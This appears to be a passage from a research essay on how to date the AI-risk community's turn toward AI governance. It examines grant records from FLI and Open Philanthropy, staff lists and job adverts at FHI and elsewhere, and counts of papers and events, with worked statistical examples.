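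The boundary between strategy and outreach moved too. Wendell Wallach, a bioethicist, received $180,000 for workshops to bring together experts who were working on the control of autonomous machines without knowing of one another's work. Farquhar counted this as outreach. A later Future of Life Institute article about the field used Wallach's research on global governance as an example of strategic work. In the same article, Owen Cotton-Barratt, a researcher at FHI and the Centre for Effective Altruism, said that deciding which kinds of safety research to support was itself strategy. By that standard, his own $119,670 award was for strategy, which is also how Farquhar classified it. But Cotton-Barratt could have done much of the project without studying a government or a company.

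Farquhar warned that he had classified the awards from their abstracts and might have misclassified some, but he thought he had the large sums right. That seems fair for the field's total. It is less reassuring for governance, where the shape of the curve depends on how one large, disputed sum, FHI's, is classified.

Looking back at the round, Open Philanthropy's staff wrote in *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017) that they had become more worried about proposals that sounded relevant to AI safety but continued what the researchers would have done anyway. Such grants can add to recorded spending on AI risk without changing what anyone works on. Many projects also had only about $60,000 a year, less than Open Philanthropy would have expected one graduate student to cost.

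### The same money in different years

Money from the Future of Life Institute (FLI) can be counted in different years, depending on whether one uses the date it was committed or the date it was spent. Musk committed $10 million in January 2015, and FLI announced its 37 awards on 1 July. It expected most of the projects to start by September and last up to three years, according to its *$11M AI safety research program launched*. FLI spent $2.9 million in 2015, about 89 per cent of it on research grants, mostly as first instalments.

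Farquhar tried to assign money to the years when the work took place. He assumed that FLI's grantees spent nothing in 2015, because universities take months to process a grant. He then assumed they spent 37 per cent of their money in 2016, 31 per cent in 2017 and the rest later. He made an exception for the Oxford centre, entering $0.13 million for 2015.

This schedule came from aggregate data and, as he said, will be wrong for individual grants. For example, AI Impacts announced that its $49,310 from FLI would cover a year's work starting in September 2015, but the spreadsheet splits the money between 2016 and 2017.

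When governance funding appears to grow depends on how the grants are dated. By award date, the eight strategy projects received $2.27 million in 2015, 34 per cent of the round. By Farquhar's dates, only $0.13 million of that belongs to 2015, and most of the increase comes in 2016, after OpenAI's founding and in the year of AlphaGo's victory. FLI had awarded the money before either event, so a historian working from annual spending could wrongly conclude that they prompted the growth.

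We need the spending date to find out how much work people did, but to learn why they did it we need the date when somebody decided to apply or to pay, which is earlier and usually harder to find.

The size of the grant round is uncertain. The awards listed in the annual report add up to $6.70 million, but the report's headline figure is $7.1 million. Future of Life Institute's *2015 AI Safety Grant Program* gives the total as $6.5 million.

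### Expensive engineers and cheap strategists

Farquhar estimated what Google DeepMind, Google Brain and OpenAI spent on safety by asking some of their researchers, and people outside the companies, how much time went into it. He assumed that each researcher cost about $300,000, including overheads and compute. He pointed out that a lightly funded researcher who left a non-profit for OpenAI would add roughly ten times as much spending to his figures without necessarily doing ten times as much work.

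These companies account for $0.70 million of the total in 2015, $1.60 million in 2016 and $2.10 million in the forecast for 2017. All of that money is for technical teams, so the figures leave out any policy work inside the companies. Excluding the companies, strategy's share still falls from 46 per cent in 2014 to 36, 30 and then 25 per cent, so high salaries explain only part of the decline. The survey also leaves out people who studied AI politics for little or no pay, as most of the Yale group did.

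### Open Philanthropy's grants

Farquhar's figures end with a forecast. The best record for later years is a list Muehlhauser published in 2020 of every Open Philanthropy grant made at least partly for its effect on AI governance. He sorted the grants into three bands by the share of each that supported governance: under 35 per cent, 35 to 90 per cent, and over 90 per cent. He described the shares as guesses and said they had no official role in budgeting.

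| Grant | Award date | Amount | Share for governance |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLI's first round | 2015 | $1.186m | Under 35% |
| OpenAI | March 2017 | $30m | 35–90% |
| UCLA School of Law | May 2017 | $1.536m | Over 90% |
| Yale, for Dafoe | July 2017 | $0.299m | Over 90% |
| Oxford, for Dafoe | 2018 | $0.430m | Over 90% |
| Center for Security and Emerging Technology | January 2019 | $55m over five years | Over 90% |

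The table has only six of the 37 grants on Muehlhauser's list, but they are enough to show how much the spending pattern depends on the way the OpenAI grant is counted. If 35 per cent of that grant went to governance, the amount was $10.5 million; if 90 per cent did, it was $27 million. Even the lower figure is more than five times the UCLA and Yale grants combined. Open Philanthropy's spending on governance rose sharply in 2017 if the OpenAI grant is included, but without it, spending rose much less that year and the sharp rise came in 2019.

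Much of the grant is counted as governance even though OpenAI was mainly a technical laboratory. Karnofsky later explained that part of the purpose was a seat on OpenAI's board, which would let Open Philanthropy help with the organisation's governance at a crucial early time. He also thought the grant dated from 2016. A commenter with apparent inside knowledge, in *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat*, recalls that Karnofsky used the position to make room for concerns about safety and governance. The commenter also recalls that Sam Altman had invited Open Philanthropy to join in, without pressing it for the money.

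Hoffman, by contrast, argued in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive* that OpenAI was mostly getting Open Philanthropy's endorsement, and calculated that the grant was larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined. If Hoffman is right about the endorsement, much of the $30 million bought an alliance, which belongs under neither research heading. But a dataset of events in the field's history, compiled in 2026, classifies the grant as technical safety.

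A seat on a laboratory's board counts as governance under Muehlhauser's definition. But it is very different from a team of lawyers or political scientists, so someone who wants to know when governance *research* grew should probably leave out the OpenAI grant.

Counting grants instead of dollars gives yet another date. Muehlhauser placed 0, 1, 3, 3, 1 and 14 grants in the top band for the years 2015 to 2020. By this count, the jump came in 2020 and 2019 was a low year, although its single top-band grant was worth $55 million.

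That grant launched the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University that advises on technology and national security. Open Philanthropy committed the money over five years, an average of $11 million a year, which was more than Farquhar had forecast for the entire field in 2017.

But it isn't clear that Farquhar would have counted CSET. He looked for people who said they were working on AI safety, and he left out near-term policy. Muehlhauser counted work that Open Philanthropy thought might improve the outcome of transformative AI, whether or not the people doing it cared about that. If we joined the two surveys into one series, part of the jump between 2017 and 2019 would come from the change in what was counted.

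### A forty-six-fold increase

Itemised grants for governance in the 2026 dataset rise more steeply, from $0.4 million in 2018 to $18.4 million in 2023, a 46-fold increase.

The apparent growth in governance funding depends heavily on the starting year. In 2018, Open Philanthropy gave Oxford $429,770 for Dafoe's research, about the dataset's total for governance that year. UCLA's law school had received more than three times that amount in 2017, according to Open Philanthropy's *UCLA School of Law*. If we start from the 2017 grants to UCLA and Yale, which total $1.84 million, the increase to 2023 is tenfold.

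The missing CSET grant is an even larger gap. The dataset's compiler quotes yearly governance figures of $0.4 million for 2018, $1.5 million for 2020, $3.6 million for 2021, $10.3 million for 2022 and $18.4 million for 2023, a total of $34.2 million. There is no figure for 2019, when CSET received its $55 million grant, although the compiler elsewhere describes that grant as the largest governance grant of its period. With its third round of funding, CSET alone had received over $100 million. The 46-fold increase from 2018 to 2023 therefore starts from a year with little funding and leaves out the largest grant.

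Even so, funding for governance may well have grown quickly after 2021. In *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, Campos and Schiff date a large shift towards policy and governance to the period after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, when Open Philanthropy and other funders rapidly increased their grants. They say the sector had concentrated mainly on technical research before then. Not all their dates are reliable (they put *Superintelligence* in 2013 instead of 2014), but their account fits Farquhar's falling shares better than a turn in 2015 does. Governance could have grown from the mid-2010s and still been the smaller part of the field until 2019 or later.

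A few very large grants also make any trend hard to measure. *Open Philanthropy's AI grants* fits a straight line to the organisation's yearly spending on AI risk from 2015 to 2021. The line rises by about $9 million a year, in 2020 dollars, but the p-value is 0.11, so a slope at least this steep in either direction would occur about one time in nine if there were no underlying trend. The fit covers all 107 of the organisation's AI grants, only some of which were for governance. Moving one governance award from January to the previous December could completely change the curve for governance spending.

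### Did funders lead or follow?

If donors caused the turn, their decisions should come before the work they funded, as FLI's call for proposals came before the Oxford centre. But Musk, whose donation made the grant round possible, said he was responding to the leading AI researchers who had signed FLI's open letter. His donation followed those researchers' worries about safety, and other researchers then used the money to work on policy.

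Open Philanthropy decided to contribute to FLI's 2015 grant round only late in the process, and completed its grant well after FLI had finished choosing projects, so the applicants cannot have been responding to its offer. In April 2017 it reported that it would probably not have funded the round's six policy and strategy projects directly, though its staff had reviewed them only briefly and had little confidence in that judgement. They thought it somewhat likely that at least some of the six would have gone ahead without the round.

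A month later Open Philanthropy awarded $1.5 million to UCLA. Two law professors, Edward Parson and Richard Re, would then use the money to hire two fellows for three years and hold meetings on the governance of advanced AI. So Open Philanthropy was willing to fund governance work in spring 2017, even if it had not been keen on the projects FLI chose.

At Yale the work began before the grant. Farquhar's spreadsheet already included Dafoe's group in February, described as "very initial", with $0.02 million for 2016 and a guess of $0.10 million for 2017. In July Open Philanthropy gave three times that guess. According to Good Ventures' *Yale University*, the money was to pay for two full-time research assistants, travel, conferences and part of the cost of Dafoe's year at FHI. The grant can explain why the group grew, but not why Dafoe started it.

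Both grants also came too late for Farquhar's February 2017 forecast, so the apparent standstill that year reflects only what he could foresee at the time. He had expected all strategy work outside FHI's macrostrategy to cost $0.84 million, while UCLA's share alone would have been about $0.5 million in a full year.

CSET depended most heavily on a funder, since the grant created it. The grant was officially awarded in January 2019, and Muehlhauser (2019) announced it on 28 February in *Supporting a New Technology Security Policy Think Tank*. Planning for a five-year institution must have begun well before January. CSET's director, Jason Matheny, had run the American intelligence community's research agency. The size of the grant is evidence of how strongly the donor believed in the project by the time of the award, but the idea could have come from Matheny, Muehlhauser or somebody else.

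Muehlhauser's description of his budget makes Open Philanthropy look less like a leader. He wrote that its annual spending on governance varied greatly with how much time staff had and, above all, with which opportunities turned up. The fourteen grants of 2020 might therefore mean that he had more time that year, or that more people had asked. He also wrote that he was often unwilling to fund work towards a goal when he could not tell whether reaching it would help or harm. Tighter regulation in America and Europe, for example, might lower the risk of catastrophe, or raise it by giving an advantage to countries with weaker safety standards. He therefore favoured research, training and advice. A donor with that policy can have plenty of money and still spend little on governance until somebody persuades him that a particular project would do good.

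## What do staff lists, job adverts and career advice show?

Records of people can in principle show whether governance work grew because members of the AI-risk community changed their minds or because other people joined, which budgets cannot show because a salary costs the same either way. Most of the people known to have taken AI governance posts between 2016 and 2018 were newcomers, but FHI had set out to hire for policy before they arrived. Staff records also show arrivals much better than changes of mind.

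### Switchers and newcomers

In an invented example, a field of 20 people has 4 working on governance. It grows to 60, with 21 on governance, and nobody leaves. Governance's share rises from 20 to 35 per cent, which could happen in very different ways.

| | Mostly newcomers | Mostly switchers |
|---|---|---|
| Old members already on governance | 4 | 4 |
| Old members who switch to it | 1 | 9 |
| Newcomers who work on it | 16 of 40 | 8 of 40 |
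| Total on governance | 21 of 60 | 21 of 60 |
| Share if nobody had switched | 33% | 20% |
| Part of the 15-point rise due to newcomers | About 13 points | None |

In the first column, 20 of the 60 people would have worked on governance even if no old member had switched, so almost all of the rise is a composition effect. In the second column, one newcomer in five chooses governance, the same proportion as in the original field. The newcomers therefore don't change the share, and the nine switchers account for the whole rise.

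The split depends somewhat on how we calculate it. In the first column, the single switcher raises governance's share among the old members by 5 points, from 20 to 25 per cent, but adds less than 2 points to its share of the enlarged field. Departures can also raise governance's share. If 8 of the original 16 technical people had left, it would have gone from 20 to 33 per cent without anyone arriving or changing their mind.

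Even a perfect count would not settle who caused the change, because old members may have decided to recruit the newcomers.

### What FHI advertised for

On 8 December 2015, three days before Musk, Altman and their colleagues announced OpenAI, Conn (2015), in *The Future of Humanity Institute Is Hiring!*, listed four research posts. Three were at the new Strategic AI Research Center:

- a technical researcher on AI safety, from a field such as computer science, mathematics or statistics;
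- a researcher on AI policy, to identify risks from future technologies and analyse ways for policy to respond, perhaps from economics, political science, another social science or risk analysis;
- a researcher on AI strategy, to study how technologies that did not yet exist might affect AI's development, from almost any background.

FHI was therefore looking for something like a political scientist three months before AlphaGo's victory and well before Dafoe joined. This suggests that the newcomers didn't cause the turn to governance at Oxford, though they may still have decided what the policy research was about and how much of it there was.

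The advert is weaker evidence of how much FHI's staff wanted such a colleague, because they had promised policy research in their application to FLI and were now filling the posts that the grant paid for. The advert also complicates the budget figures, because Farquhar counted the whole centre as strategy, but one of its first three advertised posts was for technical safety.

Job adverts show what employers were looking for, but a post may go to somebody unexpected or to nobody. Miles Brundage, who researched the malicious uses of AI, began at Oxford in July 2016, about six months after the application deadline. He may have filled the policy post, but neither the advert nor Oxford's record of his employment links him to it. Sandberg recalls that FHI's vacancies attracted a lot of interest, but that he and his colleagues often found the candidates too attached to narrow topics.

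Oxford's administration later limited hiring. According to Sandberg, much of the £13.3 million that Open Philanthropy gave FHI in 2018 remained unspent because the philosophy faculty had little capacity to process appointments and then froze them. FHI's staff numbers from these years therefore understate how many people its donors were willing to pay for.

Demand for governance researchers grew. At the end of 2017, the Future of Humanity Institute was advertising an internship in AI policy and governance alongside one in technical safety. By the summer of 2019, governance was one of its four most visible research areas. The institute was recruiting at every level up to associate professor and listed ten suitable disciplines, with international relations first. Applicants did not need to know machine learning. By then the institute had its £13.3 million, so funding could explain the difference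 between the 2015 and 2019 adverts as well as anything else.

### Contracts and arrivals

Payroll records can be wrong by years, even though they look more reliable than adverts. The University of Oxford's *AI*, a case study of influence written for Britain's 2021 assessment of university research, gives employment dates for eight researchers connected with FHI. Other records show that at least five of them were there before their listed start dates.

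| Researcher | Employed from, in Oxford's submission | Evidence of an earlier start |
|---|---|---|
| Nick Bostrom | October 2012 | Founded FHI in 2005 |
| Stuart Armstrong | August 2015 | Joined in September 2011 |
| Owain Evans | February 2017 | Joined in 2015 |
| Allan Dafoe | September 2018 | Co-directed the governance programme by the end of 2017 |
| Ben Garfinkel | October 2018 | Appears in a photograph of an FHI discussion in January 2018 |

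The earlier dates for Armstrong and Evans come from Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Future of Humanity Institute*. Sandberg also says Armstrong joined in 2011, and FHI's 2013 technical report on AI races lists Armstrong as first author, so the date in the submission cannot be when he arrived. It may be when his latest contract began, or when a particular part of the university began employing him.

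This mistake would favour one explanation over the others. The submission gives Armstrong and his colleague Owen Cotton-Barratt the same start date, 1 August 2015, exactly a month after FLI announced its grants. A historian with no other source could take this as a sign that the new money had immediately brought in new people, when one of them had been at FHI for almost four years. Taken literally, the dates also mean that seven of the eight researchers had joined since the start of 2015. Oxford chose these eight to support a case about the influence of FHI's work, so they are not a full list of its staff.

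The timeline errs in the other direction. It was meant to include every research fellow and director, but the last arrival it lists is Piers Millett, a biosecurity specialist, in August 2016. Brundage and Dafoe are missing. A count of the staff entries would therefore show no hires for FHI's AI governance programme, even though the timeline records the programme's launch twice, in late 2017 and in February 2018.

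### Volunteers, visitors and misleading titles

Some early governance researchers were paid little or nothing, including most of the Yale group in Farquhar's survey for AI Impacts. Carrick Flynn, who had a law degree from Yale, came to FHI as a volunteer. Sandberg quotes Bostrom's recollection that Flynn started with "the lowest-level office tasks". By the time of his career essay in September 2017, Flynn was a research project manager, and Brookings later described him in *Carrick Flynn* as the governance centre's founding assistant director.

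Flynn, like the Yale group, started without a salary, which is weak evidence against the money explanation. But few people can afford to volunteer for long, so money could still have determined how many stayed.

Visitors are just as easy to miss. Baobao Zhang, a doctoral student in political science at Yale, spent 2017–18 at an Oxford college, according to a CV from Syracuse University. Zhang appears in Sandberg's photograph of the governance team, and the CV lists a research affiliation with the centre from 2018. A count based on Oxford's payroll might miss Zhang, while one that added Yale's list to Oxford's list of affiliates would count Zhang twice.

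The same problem affects the best headcount of the period. At the end of 2018, GovAI reported a core team of five full-time researchers, two project managers filling one and a half posts between them, and a network of affiliates at universities including Yale and ETH Zurich. Its size could be five, about seven or considerably more, depending on whether we count the project managers and affiliates. Farquhar thought MIRI had seven research fellows at the end of 2016 and DeepMind had the equivalent of three or four full-time safety researchers. In a field this small, reclassifying a couple of people can noticeably change governance's share.

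Jack Clark's job title at OpenAI in 2018 did not mention policy, although he worked on it. The U.S. House of Representatives (2018) published a biography of him for a hearing that April, which called him "strategy and communications director" but said his work focused on AI policy and strategy. He had taken part in official fact-finding studies and had just joined a think tank's task force on AI and national security. ITU's *Commissioner — Jack Clark* records that he later became policy director. A count of people with "policy" in their titles would have missed him in 2018, and then recorded a new policy post when only his title had changed. He was also a newcomer, but he came from technology journalism rather than social science.

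DeepMind's policy staff may not have belonged to the AI-risk community. In *Why we launched DeepMind Ethics & Society*, Legassick and Harding (2017) announced a unit to study AI's effects on society. Verity Harding had previously led public policy for Google in Europe. SiliconANGLE's *Following health data controversy, Google’s DeepMind forms AI ethics unit* (2017) reported that the unit had eight staff and planned to triple in a year, and linked its creation to criticism of how DeepMind had used patients' records. If that criticism was the main motive, the unit was a response to a privacy scandal rather than part of the governance turn.

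Whether to include those eight people matters, because GovAI had fewer than eight core researchers a year later. Farquhar had already noticed many people from outside the AI safety community moving into near-term policy, but he left them out of his survey. Counting them would make the turn to governance look larger and newcomers more important to it.

The unit's launch date is also a poor guide to when DeepMind decided to create it. IBTimes UK reported that it had been in preparation for more than 18 months, which means work began in spring 2016 or earlier. The unit had six outside fellows, including Bostrom, who soon co-directed FHI's governance programme.

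### Who changed their mind?

After turning MIRI towards technical research, Luke Muehlhauser left for Open Philanthropy in 2015 and later took charge of much of its grantmaking on AI governance. He would look like a newcomer on Open Philanthropy's staff list, although he was an old member of the community whose work had changed. He had thought strategy important even at MIRI, so the new job may have changed what it made sense for him to do without changing his opinion.

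Daniel Dewey is also hard to classify. FHI hired him in 2012 as what Sandberg calls a technical safety researcher, but two years later he gave a talk on what society could do about an intelligence explosion. Sandberg also calls Armstrong technical, although Armstrong had helped write about arms control before FHI hired him and later co-wrote the race model. Someone who coded both men as technical in 2012 could record a later move to governance that mostly corrected the original label.

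Other old members were doing policy work before the FLI grants. In January 2014 Cotton-Barratt and Toby Ord helped start the Global Priorities Project, and that September Nick Beckstead, then a research fellow at FHI, and his colleagues published a policy brief on unprecedented technological risks. Neither the project nor the brief was solely about AI, but both support the steady-growth explanation, because they show that some FHI staff had begun advising on policy without a new programme, a new job title or a job advert.

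Dafoe is much more clearly a newcomer. He was a professor at Yale studying war and peace before 2016, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Allan Dafoe*. Zhang, Clark and apparently Flynn also came from outside. Of the nine people in Sandberg's photograph of the governance team, only Bostrom is among the pre-2015 arrivals listed in Timelines Wiki, but this is weak evidence because the list has gaps.

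None of these careers clearly shows somebody who had accepted the small-team scenario, gave it up and moved into governance. If the compute explanation is right, there should be such people. Their absence here is only slight evidence against it, because hiring records would rarely reveal them. A newcomer leaves an advert, a contract and a website biography, but a researcher who turns to governance without changing jobs may leave no such record.

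The distortion could be large. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the records include 80 per cent of newcomers and 20 per cent of switchers. A historian who found eight newcomers and one switcher in them should estimate that there were really ten newcomers and five switchers. Newcomers would still outnumber switchers, but by two to one instead of eight to one.

### Advice to people choosing a career

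Career advice shows when people in the field began to steer others towards it. In June 2017, the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, part of the effective altruism movement, published a guide by Brundage to working in AI policy and strategy. Flynn's essay followed in September. Both writers worked at FHI, which had been recruiting for policy for a year and a half by then, so their advice reflected existing demand from at least one employer.

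It was also too late to explain the first hires. A reader who started a doctorate in political science because of the guide would have finished it in the early 2020s. The advice could have contributed to later growth in governance, but it could hardly explain the five researchers GovAI had in 2018. Anyone using such guides as evidence needs an archived copy, because careers websites often revise pages without changing the address, so advice from 2020 can easily be mistaken for advice from 2017.

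### Counting backwards from 2025

The most comprehensive count of people in the field, a 2025 survey, estimated that about 600 worked full-time on technical AI safety and 500 on non-technical work, including governance, advocacy and some forecasting. The same researcher's estimates for 2022 were about 300 and 100. On these figures, the non-technical share rose from 25 to 45 per cent in three years, which fits a large shift towards governance after ChatGPT.

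The survey also has charts that go back to 2010, and it is tempting to read the turn off them. The underlying tables give each organisation's founding year and a single staff number, which is its recent size. Adding up the organisations that existed in a given year produces these totals:

| Year | Technical | Non-technical | Non-technical share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 56 | 49 | 47% |
| 2018 | 134 | 182 | 58% |

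The method behind this apparent turn to governance counts each organisation's recent staff in every year since it opened. It adds 40 people to the 2018 total for GovAI, which then had five full-time researchers and one and a half project manager posts. It also adds ten governance staff for DeepMind to every year from 2010, although the company's ethics unit opened in 2017, with eight staff.

The tables have other gaps that matter for the early years. They count all of FHI's staff, including Bostrom, as technical. They show MIRI's non-technical work starting in 2024, although MIRI was publishing strategic analyses ten years earlier. And they omit the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, which was already working on existential risk in 2013.

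As a rough check, the method gives 294 non-technical staff for 2022, nearly three times the 100 or so that the researcher estimated at the time. Some of the difference may come from a broader choice of organisations, but much of it must come from counting young organisations at their later size. A usable figure for 2014 would need staff lists from that year, with volunteers and visitors added and each person's work checked against what they wrote.

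## What do counts of papers, posts and events show?

Counts of papers and events give different pictures of when governance work grew. In a search of academic databases for "AI policy" and "AI governance", growth starts in 2018. In a hand-made timeline it starts in 2016, and in a newer dataset of events the steepest rise comes after 2023. None of these counts uses a single definition to track the AI-risk community's governance work from before 2013 until after 2018. Much of the difference comes from what the compilers chose to count and what they called it.

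### A bibliography that starts too late

Riedel and Deibel (2020), in *TAI Safety Bibliographic Database*, catalogued research on the safety of transformative AI. They asked 17 organisations, including MIRI, FHI, OpenAI and DeepMind, what they had published, and found more papers through review articles. They sorted the papers into technical safety and "meta safety", which covers forecasting as well as governance and policy, so the meta safety count includes surveys of when experts expect human-level AI alongside papers on treaties.

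They aimed for near-complete coverage only of conventional research publications from these organisations between 2016 and 2020, about 360 items. They also collected some 570 other items, such as blog posts and older papers, but thought that coverage too patchy to analyse. The more reliable data therefore start in 2016, after FLI had funded Oxford's strategy centre and FHI had advertised for a policy researcher, so they can't show whether governance research jumped in 2015 or had been growing for a decade.

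The list of 17 also leaves out some places where governance research was starting, such as UCLA's law school and Yale. A machine learning researcher who commented on the database found the same problem on the technical side. The database included one paper with DeepMind co-authors but left out another from the same year by the same first author, which had four times as many citations but no co-authors at DeepMind. Riedel replied that they had no easy way to track unaffiliated researchers.

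The share of meta safety papers rose in 2020, the last year covered, but this may have nothing to do with governance. Technical papers from the 17 organisations fell from 73 in 2019 to 50 in 2020, while meta safety papers did not fall. With a hypothetical 30 meta safety papers in each year, their share would have risen from 29 to 38 per cent. Riedel and Deibel considered the pandemic, missing records and a move to other formats, but could not explain the drop. When blog posts are included, technical output rose from 125 items to 161, so some of the apparent turn to governance may only be technical researchers writing posts instead of papers.

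One list excluded any paper that somebody would probably have written without worrying about transformative AI. Maas's *Advanced AI Governance* used almost the opposite rule. It included anything that helps to answer part of the governance problem, even a history of another technology by an author with no interest in AI. Combining the two lists would make governance research appear to grow where the second list begins, because its inclusion rule is broader.

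Maas estimated that the review covered at best about 70 per cent of the work on many of its questions, partly because much of the important work is unpublished. The review is arranged by topic and gives no yearly totals. A reader could count its references by year, but the count would include only work that a later reviewer found useful and would leave out early memos that have been forgotten.

### New names for the same work

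The subject has been called "singularity strategy", "AI strategy", "AI policy" and "AI governance". A search for the newer names can therefore appear to show a turn to governance when people only renamed their work.

In *AI safety* (2020), Juric, Sandic and Brcic searched Scopus, Web of Science and Google Scholar for papers from 1985 to 2019, with a separate query for each part of the field. The policy query was "AI policy" or "AI governance", and they found no significant amount of work until 2018, followed by two years of strong growth. The ethics query included several older terms, such as "friendly AI", "superintelligence" together with "risk", and "existential risk" together with "AI". That literature grew steadily from 2003 and faster from 2010.

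The policy result on its own suggests an abrupt turn in 2018, but it may miss the main earlier texts on AI politics because their titles contain neither phrase. These texts are *Arms control and intelligence explosions*, *Racing to the Precipice*, *Responses to Catastrophic AGI Risk* and *Superintelligence*. If the ethics query found them, they were added to the ethics curve when they belonged in the policy curve.

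The ethics curve can't serve as a proxy for early governance research either, because the same query included "machine ethics", a separate field that tries to build moral reasoning into machines. According to the *Timeline of AI safety*, that field took shape at a symposium in 2005, so machine ethics may account for much of the curve's early growth.

Juric and colleagues adjusted their queries until about 90 per cent of the results were on topic. This limits false hits, but it doesn't measure how many relevant papers a query missed. Judging by their reference list, the number could be large. They cite six surveys of AI policy, and only Dafoe's 2018 agenda has either phrase in its title. The others include *Smart Policies for Artificial Intelligence*, which Brundage co-wrote in 2016, and *Governing artificial intelligence*. The query covered more than titles, so it may have caught some of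 these, but searching for an exact phrase is clearly a poor way to find relevant papers.

Institution names have the same problem. Oxford's group was called the Strategic AI Research Center in 2015 and the Governance of AI Program by the end of 2017. A search for "governance" finds only the later name, and a search for the exact phrase "AI governance" finds neither.

Newer labels also attract people with no connection to the AI-risk community. The journals that Juric and colleagues name for AI policy include *Computer Law and Security Review* and *Ethics and International Affairs*, whose authors may never have thought about superintelligence. Their papers presumably account for some of the growth after 2018.

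Grouping texts by similarity reduces the reliance on labels. *Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right* (2024) reports that Kirchner and colleagues used this method and found five clusters in the alignment literature. One was AI governance, which they took to cover the social and political side of the transition to advanced AI. A yearly count of texts in that cluster would be more useful than a keyword search, but vocabulary could still skew it. For example, a 2009 essay about the singularity and arms control might be grouped with other essays about the singularity rather than with work on governance.

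Compilers who read every item can also create the appearance of a turn to governance by how they categorise the items. The 2026 dataset with the forty-six-fold rise in governance grants lists 323 events, with separate headings for "macrostrategy" and "governance". The compiler groups macrostrategy with forecasting and mathematical theories of agents, and governance with field-building. The first group falls from 67 per cent of events in 2005–13 to 6 per cent in 2024–26, while governance becomes the largest single heading. As with Oxford's budget lines, part of this shift could be the same people doing similar work under a new heading.

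### Papers that appear late or never

Riedel and Deibel dated preprints by their first appearance, then switched to the date of formal publication once a journal accepted the paper. *Cheating Death in Damascus*, a paper on decision theory by Levinstein and Soares, was available by 2017 but counts towards 2020. The same rule would move FHI's model of an AI race from 2013 to 2016, the first year of the main count. A past year's total can also shrink as its preprints reach journals, which makes the most recent year look busier than it was.

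Other delays push the latest figure down. Authors take time to tell their employers about new papers, and review articles can't list later work. Riedel and Deibel could not say how far the two effects cancelled out.

Counts miss work that is never published. In late 2018 MIRI announced that it would keep most of its research private by default. Its technical researchers kept working but largely disappeared from later counts, which raises governance's share even if the amount of governance work stays the same. Governance work is at least as easy to miss, because much of it ends in a conversation with an official or an unpublished memo.

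From 2016 to 2021, one donor wrote yearly literature reviews comparing what each organisation had published with what it had spent. The reviews concentrated on papers because they are easier to judge than meetings or advice. The donor also thought that pushing governments to regulate before leading AI researchers agreed would probably do harm, and by 2018 valued strategy papers less because fewer were changing the donor's mind.

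By a rough count of titles, the bibliography for 2016 has five works on governing AI and the one for 2017 has three new ones. The count probably fell mainly because FHI, which set up its governance programme in 2017, asked to be left out of that year's review. The drop therefore doesn't show that governance research shrank. The donor did briefly praise two FHI papers, on training a machine to avoid catastrophic mistakes and on why we see no aliens, but neither was about governance.

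The review for 2016 also contained little about CSER at Cambridge. CSER had run many events and helped win the Leverhulme funding for Cambridge's AI centre, but its website listed no published research. Almost nothing would appear in any bibliography from an institute that spent its first years persuading people and raising money.

### Well-documented years

Lists of events can include meetings, speeches and the founding of organizations, so they avoid some of these gaps. But they depend on how thoroughly their compilers searched each period.

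Excluding grants, the 2026 dataset lists only five events for 2005–12, all of them the founding of an organisation. It omits Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter and Shulman's 2009 paper. For the two and a half years from the start of 2024, it lists 82 events, 26 of them about governance. The compiler warns that these counts reflect how much was recorded rather than how much happened. Several rounds of searching current official pages and laboratory announcements added recent events, while older ones came largely from retrospective accounts.

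The compiler lists four governance events in 2017–19, five in 2022–23 and 26 in 2024–26, or about 1.3, 2.5 and 10 a year. Measuring governance as a share of all events in each period removes some of the distortion and shows a smaller rise, from 15 per cent in 2022–23 to 32 per cent in 2024–26. This comparison still assumes that the compiler searched for laws and for technical papers with equal effort in both periods. Many of the 26 events are also summits and statutes, which governments produce and which would have been news whether or not the AI-risk community had changed its priorities.

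The *Timeline of AI safety* is sparser but covers the relevant years. Its entries for 2013–17 give the following totals, though another reader might classify a few entries differently.

| | 2013 | 2014 | 2015 | 2016 | 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All entries | 6 | 12 | 20 | 19 | 25 |
| Entries on governance | 0 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Governance's share | 0% | 8% | 5% | 21% | 20% |
| Grants from Open Philanthropy | 0 | 0 | 1 | 5 | 7 |

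The four entries behind the jump in 2016 do not look like a turn to governance by people worried about AI risk. Three involve the Obama administration: a workshop on AI safety that the White House science office co-sponsored, a conversation in which Obama discussed AI risk, and two White House reports that share an entry. The fourth is the Partnership on AI, which large technology companies founded. All five entries for 2017, by contrast, come from the AI-risk community or its funders: FLI's Asilomar principles, the grants to UCLA and Yale, Brundage's career guide and FHI's governance programme.

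This order slightly supports the explanation that governments became interested first and the community responded. The support is only slight because the single governance entry for 2015, Oxford's strategy centre, came before any of the White House events.

The compilers try to include most of Open Philanthropy's grants in AI safety, so the timeline became denser once that funder became active. Without those grants, governance's share of entries falls from 29 per cent in 2016 (four of 14) to 17 per cent in 2017 (three of 18). For the years since 2000, the compilers also favoured notable commentary and work that changed the discussion. They left out Shulman's 2009 paper and the 2013 report on AI races. Such a rule tends to hide steady growth, because early work in a small literature is rarely notable.

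### From four papers to nine

Suppose the number of governance papers rises from 4 in one year to 9 in the next. It has more than doubled, which sounds like strong evidence of a change. If the underlying rate had stayed the same, though, each of the 13 papers would have been equally likely to fall in either year, like the toss of a coin. There are 8,192 ways for 13 tosses to come out. Adding up the ways to get nine, ten, eleven, twelve or thirteen papers in the second year gives:

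**(715 + 286 + 78 + 13 + 1) ÷ 8,192 = 0.13**

A constant rate would therefore produce an apparent rise at least this uneven about 13 per cent of the time, or in about one of every seven or eight fields where the rate had not changed.

The calculation treats the papers as independent, which makes the rise look more impressive than it is. Several papers can come from one grant, workshop or productive author. Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, for example, wrote two of the three governance works in the donor's list for 2017.

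The timeline's jump from one governance entry in 2015 to four in 2016 is weaker evidence still, since chance would produce a split at least that uneven 19 per cent of the time. The evidence is stronger when the years are grouped, with governance making up 2 of the 38 entries for 2013–15 and 9 of the 44 for 2016–17. If the 11 governance entries were scattered at random among all 82, nine or more would land in the later years about 4 per cent of the time. That is suggestive, but the figure rises to 7 per cent if just one of the 2016 entries, such as the workshop on AI safety, is not counted as governance.

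### Looking for a break

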